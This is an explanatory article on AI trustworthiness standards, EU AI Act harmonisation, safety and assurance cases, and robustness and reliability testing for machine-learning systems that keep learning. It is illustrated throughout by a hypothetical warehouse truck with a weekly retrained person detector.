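# Trustworthiness standards for AI and their use in assurance cases for systems that keep learning

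## What standards, assurance cases and learning systems are

In AI engineering, trustworthiness is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets its stakeholders' expectations. Standards bodies break it down into properties such as robustness, reliability, transparency and openness to human oversight, and set out how to test or document some of them. An assurance case is an argument, based on evidence, that a particular system has such a property in a particular setting. It is usually called a safety case when the property is safety. Standards and assurance cases both come from industries whose products mostly stay the same after testing. Many AI systems change after release because their developers keep training them on data from use, so it is an open question how far earlier tests and arguments still hold.

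The running example is a hypothetical driverless warehouse truck that shares its aisles with people and must stop for them. It meets a person 100 times a day. Reliability engineers call each meeting a demand, meaning an occasion on which the system has to perform its function. The truck relies on a camera and a person detector, a machine-learning model that reports whether an image contains a person and where. The operator retrains the detector every week on footage from the site. If the truck runs seven days a week, each version of the detector handles 700 demands before a new one replaces it.

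### Technical standards

A technical standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after its members reached consensus. This is close to the formal definition in *Consumers and Standards*, an introduction for the general public from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Consensus means that no important interested party maintains its opposition on a point of substance, so it does not require unanimity. The need for consensus can make standards vague. *What are Standards?*, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), describes a published standard as what the group was prepared to publish, which may lack detail or criteria that some members wanted.

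ISO is a network of national standards bodies, one per country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is its equivalent for electrical technology. The two run a joint committee for information technology, which is why AI standards tend to carry the prefix "ISO/IEC". National bodies write their own standards and also adopt international ones. For example, ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, is called ANSI/AAMI/ISO 14971 in the United States and EN ISO 14971 in Europe. European national bodies also work together in CEN and, for electrical technology, CENELEC. Organisations outside this official network also publish standards, including IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and UL, an American organisation best known for testing product safety.

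An international standard takes about three years to develop on average, according to ISO, and ISO's members review each standard at least once every five years. In three years, the warehouse truck's detector would go through about 156 versions.

Following a standard is voluntary unless a regulator refers to it in a binding rule. European Union law also has an intermediate arrangement, the harmonised standard. When the European Commission wants technical detail to support a law such as the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, it sends a request to CEN and CENELEC. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process that follows. A joint committee drafts the standard, with an annex that maps its requirements to provisions of the law. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping, and the national bodies vote.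 Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may comply in another way, but it then has to justify its method in detail.

Standards also differ in what they cover. A product standard for driverless trucks could require the truck to stop within a certain distance of a person. A test method standard would specify how to measure that distance, including where to place a dummy, how many runs to make and what to record. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, so it could require the truck's operator to assign responsibility for safety, keep records of each retraining and review the risks every year.

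Outsiders easily misread certificates for management systems. ISO sorts these standards into type A, which contain requirements, and type B, which contain only guidance. Its standard on AI management systems is type A. An organisation can claim to conform only to requirements, and it needs evidence for the claim, usually from an audit. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that the organisation's own staff or outsiders can carry out the audit, but only a third-party audit can lead to certification. A certificate is evidence that the warehouse operator has a working procedure for handling risk. It contains no figure for how often the detector misses a person, and an operator with excellent procedures may still have a poor detector.

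Standards use auxiliary verbs to distinguish requirements from other statements. Bisconti and Galisai give the European usage: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. IEEE's style manual, as reproduced in Electric Book Works' *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, gives "should", "may" and "can" the same meanings and bars writers from using "must" or "will" for requirements. If a standard said "The operator shall test each new version of the detector before installing it," an operator who skipped the test could not claim to conform. If "should" replaced "shall", the operator could skip the test and still conform. The sentence "Retraining can reduce accuracy" imposes no requirement. So when a company says a standard "covers" retraining, the standard may only recommend practices or describe possibilities. European drafters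 also classify each clause as normative, meaning that it is part of what a user has to follow, or informative, meaning that it is there to help.

### Assurance cases

Committees write standards for many products at once. An assurance case addresses a narrower question, such as whether a particular truck is safe in a particular warehouse. The 2021 assurance case standard from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of safety engineers, expects an assurance case to give convincing reasons and evidence that a product, service or organisation will work as it should "for a defined application in a defined environment". A case made for the truck in one warehouse therefore does not cover the same truck in a hospital corridor.

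The idea comes from industries in which one accident can kill many people. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) traces it in Britain to nuclear power, where every plant needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Chemical plants came next. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and a disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later prompted a European directive. From 1984, British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports on their own sites. The offshore oil industry remained outside these arrangements until 1988, when the disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was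 that regulations should oblige operators to submit a safety case for each installation. The regulations followed in 1992. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes them as implementing some of Cullen's principal recommendations.

In all the British regimes, the operator writes the case and an independent regulator judges it. The regulator can stop the activity if the case has serious shortcomings. The reasoning is that whoever creates a risk should manage it, and that the operator knows the plant better than any inspector can. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case. On one oil platform from the 1970s, the people preparing the case noticed long stretches of pressure-relief piping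 without emergency shutdown valves, and the operator spent about £6 million fixing this. Wilkinson also reports that some poor installations had safety cases that made them look better than they were. These are isolated examples from an official who favoured the system, and they don't show how many accidents safety cases prevent.

Under the offshore regime, Wilkinson explains, the description in a case has the force of law once the regulator has accepted it, and running the installation in any other way is an offence. An oil platform changes when somebody decides to modify it, so the operator can revise the case first. The warehouse truck's learning system produces a new detector every Monday, so a case that described the detector would need revising every week.

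An assurance case has three basic ingredients. The claim is what the author asserts, the evidence is the test results, analyses or records behind it, and the argument is the reason why this evidence supports this claim. For the truck, a very small case could look like this:

| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this warehouse, the detector misses people no more often than the site's risk assessment allows. |
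| Argument | The test images come from the aisles and shifts in which the truck works, so the miss rate in the test is a fair estimate of the miss rate in use. |
| Evidence | Report of the test on version 12 of the detector, with the number of people it missed. |

Laying the case out this way lets a critic challenge each part separately. The test report may be accurate and the argument still fail, for instance because nobody collected images from the night shift. Or both may be sound for the version that was tested, but the truck may now be running version 13, which they don't cover.

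Real cases contain hundreds of such boxes, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. The most common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s and SCSC now maintains as a standard. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and appears in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it. A "solution", in a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Solid arrows run from each element to whatever supports it, so a reader starts with the overall claim at the top and works down to the evidence. Loops are not allowed, because a claim could then support itself. A strategy also cannot point directly to a solution, so a strict GSN drawing of the truck's case would need a fourth box between the argument and the evidence, containing a smaller goal such as "Version 12 stayed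 within the permitted miss rate in the test".

Other symbols record the argument's context, assumptions and unfinished parts. A context box could hold the layout and lighting of the warehouse. An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, which the standard defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. For the truck, "Workers wear high-visibility vests" would be an assumption. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not yet developed the argument for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes the claim tree, which serves much the same purpose with fewer symbols.

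A tidy diagram can contain a bad argument, and SCSC itself points out that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true. *Argument-based assurance cases*, AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, contains an example that illustrates the problem. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that the developers trained it on difficult examples that imitate harsh real-world conditions, and the evidence would be records of that training. Those records would show what the developers did, but it would take a test result to show how well the system copes with such conditions.

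### Systems that keep learning

A machine-learning model contains many numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs on example data are good enough. The finished detector takes an image *x* and uses its parameters θ to compute an output *f*(*x*; θ). The ways a system can keep learning after release differ in which parts of this expression they change, and when.

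With a locked model, θ stays the same between approved versions. Whether the detector is good or bad, in the simplest case it gives the same answer to the same image in June as in January.

Under periodic retraining, which the warehouse uses, engineers collect new data, train a new version and install it in place of the old one. The truck's parameters change only when engineers install a new version. Someone can test that version between training and installation.

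Online learning removes the pause, because the model adjusts its parameters slightly after each new input while it is in use. An online version of the truck's detector might treat a worker's press of the emergency stop as a sign that it had just missed someone, and adjust its parameters immediately. By evening, it would differ slightly from the detector that started the shift, and nobody would have examined the changes.

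Terms vary between documents. A draft ISO technical specification on machine learning in medical devices distinguishes a model that needs retraining after a period of use from one that learns continuously from patient data. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, contrasts a locked model with "continual" learning, after which the same input may produce a different output. Continual learning typically follows a well-defined process for making and validating changes. Here, continuous learning means any change that a person or automatic process makes to a deployed model using data gathered in use, whether once a week or after every image.

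A system can also change while its parameters stay fixed, if it stores information and reads it back later. An assistant built on a language model may keep notes on earlier conversations and add them to its input in the next one. The truck could keep a map of the places where people have stepped out in front of it, and slow down there. The expression is now *f*(*x*, *m*; θ), where *m* is the stored memory, which grows every day. So a truck with a locked model can react to the same camera image differently than it did in its tests, even though an inspector would find its parameter file identical to the approved one.

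Regulators still tend to treat learning systems as a special case. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), applies to machine learning in medical devices generally. It makes some recommendations for adaptive models, but says that these models may need additional considerations and that the framework is not meant to be comprehensive.

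### Drift

Even a fully locked system can get worse because its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift and distinguish two forms. Here, the input *x* is a camera image, and the correct output *y* is whether it shows a person for whom the truck must stop.

Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), how often each kind of input occurs, while P(*y* | *x*), the relation between an input and its correct answer, stays the same. In winter the workers put dark coats on over their high-visibility vests. The detector should still label them as people, but it saw few people in dark coats in training and may now miss more of them. The assumption in the oval is also no longer true, although nobody has changed the truck or its safety case. *FDA Publishes Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, a 2024 note by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the FDA defines "data drift" as a change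 in the input data, which is close to covariate shift, and that data drift remains a concern for the agency.

Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), which means that the correct answer for the same image changes. Suppose the truck has been treating a worker sitting on a forklift as part of a vehicle and only giving way. After a near miss, the site manager decides that the truck must stop fully for forklift drivers as well. The images look the same as before, but the old answer is now wrong for those that show a forklift driver.

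Weekly retraining may help with either form, but not automatically. December footage contains dark coats, and a detector trained on it with correct labels can learn to find them. Footage from before the manager's decision still has the old labels for forklift drivers, so each retraining teaches the detector the old rule again until somebody relabels the footage.

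## The properties that standards count as trustworthiness

Weekly retraining can improve some properties of the warehouse truck and worsen others. For example, a new detector may find more people in dark coats but be harder to explain. Calling the truck trustworthy therefore requires deciding which properties count. Five documents are common starting points, and they list different properties.

### Five lists

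The broadest list is in ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary that covers products, services, data and organisations of all kinds. It defines trustworthiness and gives fifteen example characteristics, including accountability and usability. According to the vocabulary, the relevant characteristics depend on the sector and the product.

ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) is an overview of trustworthiness in AI. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. Its definition of trustworthiness names twelve characteristics. Most of the report surveys weaknesses of AI systems and possible remedies, so it also discusses explainability, controllability and bias, which are not in the definition. It does not cover levels of trustworthiness, so nobody can use it to grade a system.

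ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a quality model from software engineering, meaning a tree of broad characteristics divided into narrower ones. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, the existing model for ordinary software, by adding branches for AI. For example, it adds robustness under reliability, and "intervenability", an operator's ability to step in quickly enough to prevent harm, under security.

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the others, because a system that gives wrong answers is of little use even if it is private and explainable.

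The fifth list is the seven requirements in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The group started from fundamental rights, which helps explain why its list includes the well-being of society and the environment.

In the table, "yes" means the property is a list item, alone or paired with another. "Under" is followed by the heading that contains the property, and "discussed" means the text covers it outside the definition.

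| Property | TS 5723 | TR 24028 | 25059 | NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Discussed | Under functional suitability, as "correctness" | Under "valid and reliable" | Under technical robustness and safety |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under technical robustness and safety |
| Robustness | Yes | Discussed | Under reliability | Under "valid and reliable" | Yes |
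| Safety | Yes | Yes | Under freedom from risk | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under technical robustness and safety |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Under usability and under satisfaction | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | – | Discussed | – | Yes | Under transparency |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Under security | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Under security, as "confidentiality" | Yes | Yes |
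| Fairness | – | Discussed, as bias | Under freedom from risk | Yes | Yes |
| Human control | Yes | Discussed | Under usability and under security | – | Yes |
| Society and environment | – | – | Under freedom from risk | – | Yes |
| Ability to learn | – | – | Under functional suitability | – | – |

Citations of these lists need to give the edition, because the lists can change. ISO published 25059, its quality model for AI, in 2023 and based it on the 2011 version of 25010, its general software model, which it replaced a few months later. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. The European expert group finished its work in 2020, so its list is unlikely to change.

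The last row matters most for systems that keep learning. ISO/IEC 25059 calls this property functional adaptability, meaning how accurately a system can take in information from data or its own earlier actions and use it in later predictions. A detector that learns about dark coats in December does much better on this property than a locked detector. In the other four lists, learning counts only through its effects on other properties, such as accuracy and safety.

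### Words with two meanings

The definition of robustness varies between documents. ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as the degree to which a system keeps its functional correctness under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests can show. TS 5723 defines it as the ability to keep up performance under "a variety of circumstances". Tests in dim light, dust and glare could support a claim of robustness in this narrower sense, provided that the report lists those conditions.

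NIST uses the second definition and adds that a robust system should keep harm low in unexpected settings. If the truck's camera fogs up and the truck stops until someone wipes the lens, it does no work while it waits, but it meets NIST's added requirement. The European expert group's category of technical robustness is broader still and includes resistance to hacking.

Definitions of accountability vary even more. The software model behind ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as the ability to trace an action to whoever or whatever carried it out, and so lists it under security. The European expert group uses the word to mean audits, reports of harm and redress for the people affected. If the warehouse had a flawless log of who installed each detector but gave an injured worker no way to complain, it would meet the first definition but not the second.

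### When two properties conflict

All five documents cover both accuracy and privacy, and the two can conflict. The truck's weekly retraining uses footage of 700 encounters with people. If the workers object to the recording and the operator agrees to delete all footage after 24 hours, privacy improves, but Monday's retraining has only Sunday's 100 encounters.

The loss mainly affects rare situations. If one encounter in a hundred involves someone kneeling, and encounters are independent of each other, a full week of 700 encounters includes seven kneeling people on average. The chance that it includes none is 0.99^700, or less than 0.1%. With a single day of 100 encounters, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so in more than a third of weeks the new training data would show no kneeling person.

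The operator could blur faces and keep the footage longer, though a detector trained on it might learn to rely on the blur to recognize people. NIST acknowledges that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and the European expert group asks developers to document such trade-offs, but neither specifies how much accuracy to give up for privacy. The operator has to choose a retention period, and the truck's assurance case should record the choice because it affects how much evidence there is about rare cases.

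### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI management system standard that organisations can be certified against. It requires an organisation to set a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records which it applies and justifies leaving out the others.

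One control covers verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The organisation has to define and document its own measures and criteria for these checks. One warehouse operator could accept a detector that misses one person in 1,000, while another could insist on one in 100,000. Both could hold the same certificate, because the auditor examines whether each has a suitable procedure and follows it.

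The European Commission found a different problem when it considered the standard for use under the AI Act. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, and an organisation looks at what could keep it from reaching its objectives. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes this as organisational risk, whereas the AI Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A truck that injures a worker is a risk in both senses. Missed delivery targets are a risk only in ISO's. Because of this difference, and because the two kinds of management system have different aims, the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for systems that could seriously harm people's health,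 safety or rights.)

### The European standards in December 2026

CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote their own standard for Article 17. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, sent a draft to national members in October 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the two bodies adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

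In the October 2025 draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality means compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. The draft covers testing, data, suppliers, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and changes to AI systems. An annex compares the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to that standard can see which parts of its management system it may be able to reuse.

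*Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a provider that implements EN 18286 gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That article concerns the provider's organisation, so the standard's legal effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests with the claim "This standard changes everything." The requirements for the system itself, from risk management to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are in Articles 9 to 15. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2025 for standards on these too, but they were still drafts or plans in late 2026. A truck maker could therefore comply fully with the only cited standard and gain no presumption that its detector is accurate enough.

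A "pr" before "EN" marks a draft. The committee finished a version of prEN 18228, on risk management, in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness. The draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members in May 2026 for the enquiry, when outsiders can comment. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, had its public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July.

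The committee has split prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", into five parts:

- Part 1, on logging, entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives a due date of 12 February 2025, more than fifteen months earlier.
- Part 2 covers transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for it, still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. DIN dates its edition of the draft January 2027.
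- Part 3 covers human oversight, and DIN dates its edition of the draft September 2026.
- Part 4, on accuracy, became a separate project on 4 August 2026. DIN lists no draft.
- Part 5, on robustness, started on the same day, and DIN lists no draft of it either.

The standards for accuracy and robustness are thus the furthest behind, although these properties matter most for whether the truck will notice a person. After the enquiry, the existing drafts still have to go through a formal vote and an assessment by the European Commission, which is relying on its own officials for the assessment instead of outside consultants. In a trial review of all the drafts in February 2025, the officials found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fit together. One of their criteria is that tests should be reproducible.

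The delays have already changed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late standards among the reasons compliance became a heavier burden than expected. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU laws apply from 2 August 2028. The truck's detector exists to protect people, so the second date is more relevant to its maker, although the Omnibus also amends the separate regulation on machinery.

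EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard must enter enquiry by December 2026 to be ready for the first of these dates, which does not look achievable for accuracy and robustness. The Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

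### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

Measurement alone cannot settle how many missed people are too many, so somebody has to decide. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, is Teresa Anjinho. She made a similar point in September 2025 when she opened an inquiry into the AI standards. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and protection of rights.

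Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies were writing the rules for their own products in private. It identified 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reports that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while 9% represented civil society.

The European Commission replied in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 experts. The Commission agreed that industry had the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. These figures don't settle the dispute, because the campaigners had identified only some of the members and an independent expert may have companies as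 clients. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

The number of experts a group has is also an imperfect measure of its influence, because the national standards bodies cast the votes. In slides for a CEN and CENELEC event, ETUC (2026) pointed out that it does not have 34 experts, one for each national member. It described its right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and complained that only professional standardisers can afford to take part. The EU does subsidise such groups, and ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, according to the European Commission.

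Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. The Commission has defended this confidentiality by arguing that anyone may ask a national body for a place on the committee or comment during the enquiry. It also argued that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Campaigners proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, but the Commission refused because those rules ban conflicts of interest and would exclude the companies that build AI systems.

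The enquiry partly addresses the complaint. It shows outsiders the wording the committee has settled on, but not who proposed a weaker limit for some property or what the objections were. The minutes would be the natural place to look for that.

Price is a separate barrier. DIN sells the 24-page draft on logging from €90.50 (*AI trustworthiness framework* series, 2026) and the draft on human oversight from €105.20. In March 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards once it has cited them, which now includes EN 18286, but argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. Anjinho noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission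 ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on papers from the drafting process.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It credited the Commission with holding the standards bodies to account, reviewing the substance of their standards and working to involve civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which published its defence of the closed meetings before she made them.

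## How robustness and reliability are tested

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance under stated disturbances, such as poor light. Reliability is the probability that it works without failure over a stated number of uses, in stated conditions. A system can be reliable without being robust. For example, the warehouse truck's detector could lose much of its accuracy in dim light and still be reliable in a warehouse that is almost always bright.

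### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC have a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of machine-learning model that most person detectors use. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview without requirements. CEN/CENELEC adopted it in Europe in December 2023. It uses the same broad definition of robustness as ISO/IEC 25059, but its procedure tests only whether a system meets a goal the evaluators choose. They choose the goal and a metric, plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goal. If it hasn't, they go back to the step that needs correcting. Part 1 warns against vague goals such as robustness to inputs unlike the training data. With such a goal, the same network could pass or fail completely, depending on which inputs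 the evaluators pick.

Part 1 sorts the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and how much that performance varies with conditions. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement, as when engineers watch the truck at work for a week and decide whether it behaves acceptably. Each provides partial evidence, so evaluators usually combine them.

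ISO/IEC published part 2, on formal methods, in August 2023. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, ISO/IEC (2025), and the voting on it had closed by 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC entry in Serbia's standards catalogue. The published ISO/IEC (2023) text of part 2 covers four properties, which the draft of part 3 also uses:

- Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes.
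- Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves when the input changes.
- Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output, for example whether the detector reacts to a person or to the yellow line on the floor beside them.
- Reachability concerns a system that acts on the network's outputs step after step. An evaluator could ask whether the truck can ever end up within half a metre of a person.

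### What a formal proof covers

Formal methods mostly deal with local robustness, which concerns the surroundings of one particular input. Let *x* be a camera image, stored as a list of pixel brightnesses, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel. The detector is locally robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′; θ) = *f*(*x*; θ) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the largest difference between the two images in any one pixel. If the output is a number, such as the distance to the person, exact equality is too strict, and the condition becomes |*f*(*x*′; θ) − *f*(*x*; θ)| ≤ δ for some tolerance δ.

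If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, most pixels can take five values, so a thumbnail of only 1,000 pixels has about 5^1000, or 10^699, permitted versions. Nobody can test them one by one, but a proof can cover them all. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of part 2 describes writing the network as a mathematical function, stating the requirement mathematically, and using software to check whether the function meets the requirement. The software may find a proof, find a counterexample or reach no conclusion.

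One technique, abstract interpretation, starts with a box that contains all the permitted images and calculates, layer by layer, a box that contains everything the network could compute from them. If the final box contains only outputs that mean "person", the proof is complete. But the boxes are larger than necessary, so the final one may include outputs that don't mean "person" and that no permitted image produces, which makes the check inconclusive. According to a robustness guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, boxes are fast enough for very large networks, but more exact shapes are not.

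A successful proof is stronger than any number of tests, but it applies to only one image, so a set of 1,000 photographs needs 1,000 proofs. It also shows only that the answer stays the same. If the detector misses the person in *x*, the proof shows that it misses them in every permitted version too. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image and is therefore perfectly robust.

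Testing with a small ε also reveals little about how the detector performs in a dark aisle. Halving the light lowers a pixel value from 200 to about 100, a change far larger than the tolerance of 2. Raising ε to 100 wouldn't help, because the permitted images would then include some in which the person can't be distinguished from the background, and the detector should not label those "person".

A better approach, which AESIA recommends for formal methods, is to describe the disturbance by a number that can vary within limits. For dim light, the evaluator could multiply every pixel by a factor *b* and try to prove that the detector still finds the person for every *b* between 0.5 and 1. For partly hidden people, the numbers could be the position and size of a grey rectangle that covers part of the body. These proofs would cover only simplified disturbances, because real darkness also adds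 noise and blur, and real shelves don't look like grey rectangles.

The evaluator must also state the claim's limits. According to a face-capture example in the ISO/IEC draft of part 2, detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. The truck's maker might similarly limit its claim to people whose bodies are at least 40% visible. The claim would then not cover someone almost entirely hidden behind a pallet, who may be about to step into the aisle. The truck would need another safeguard for such cases, such as a lower speed near pallets.

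Finally, a proof applies only to the network as the evaluator modelled it. Engineers often reduce a network's numerical precision so that it runs faster on the truck's own computer, and this can change its outputs. The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 recommends statistical tests after such a change to check that the network still meets its thresholds.

### What a statistical test covers

A statistical test runs the network on a sample of inputs and estimates how often it fails. The simplest method in the ISO/IEC draft of part 3 compares performance in normal and disturbed conditions. Suppose the detector finds 990 of 1,000 people in photographs taken in good light and 975 in darkened copies. Its performance has dropped by 1.5 percentage points. The detector counts as robust to this disturbance if the permitted drop is 2 points, but not if it is 1 point. The draft therefore requires evaluators to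 set the threshold before the test, so that they can't choose one to fit the result.

An average can hide changes in opposite directions. In the darkened copies, the detector might miss 25 people it had found before and find the 10 it had missed. The drop is still 15 people in 1,000, but the answer has changed for 35. Another method in the draft counts the individual cases that fail, which in a stability test are these 35. A stability test compares outputs with each other, so it needs no labels. The warehouse operator could darken a week of footage and run the test without paying anyone to mark where the people are, but the test would not reveal a person the detector missed in both versions.

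Disturbances can also be worse in combination than separately. The draft requires evaluators to test each one separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations. For example, the detector may recognise a partly hidden worker by the bright vest, and a worker in dim light by the outline of the whole body. When a worker leans out from behind a pallet in the dark, the detector can use neither the vest nor the outline, so it may miss them.

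If one in a million disturbed versions of an image causes a miss, an evaluator who samples at random will need about a million attempts to see one. Multilevel splitting, which the draft mentions and Dong and colleagues use, looks for rare failures in stages. The software generates random disturbances, keeps the tenth that bring the detector closest to a miss, generates more disturbances like those, and repeats. If it reaches actual misses after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This estimate depends on the kind of disturbance sampled, so one based on random pixel noise has no bearing on shelves.

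The draft calls statistical methods of this kind "not sound" in the logical sense, meaning that passing the test does not guarantee robustness. A system may give the right answer for every sampled image and still fail on one that lies between them. However, these methods can test a far wider range of conditions than a proof can cover, and any failure they find is real.

The draft gives no general figures for an acceptable drop or failure rate, so the organisation has to choose and justify thresholds for its own task. After release, it has to collect representative data regularly and test against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. If the network keeps learning, it has to assess each updated version on both the new and previous data distributions. For example, the truck's December detector would also have to pass on summer footage, in case learning to detect people in dark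 coats made it worse at detecting people in T-shirts.

### Robust in what respect, and against what

An organisation could follow these procedures and still prove very little, for instance by dimming the test images only slightly. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A robustness claim must specify "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must remain stable, and "robustness to what", the disturbances it must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

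Testing a detector often involves deciding whether to prioritise recall, the share of people it finds, or precision, the share of its alarms that are really people. Tamponi and colleagues mention a filter for children's videos, which should favour precision because showing a harmful video is worse than withholding a harmless one. A shop that wants to catch thieves may favour recall and accept false alarms. The truck needs high recall, but recall alone is not enough, because a detector that reported a person in every image would have perfect recall and would stop the truck from ever moving.

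So a usable claim for the truck might read: "Recall at distances of up to 10 metres falls by no more than one percentage point, and the truck makes no more than ten false stops per shift, when the lighting falls from 200 to 50 lux, a shelf hides up to 60% of a person's body, or both." The numbers are invented, but they are specific enough for a critic to object to any of them. For example, the warehouse may have corners darker than 50 lux, or the truck may need more than 10 metres to stop.

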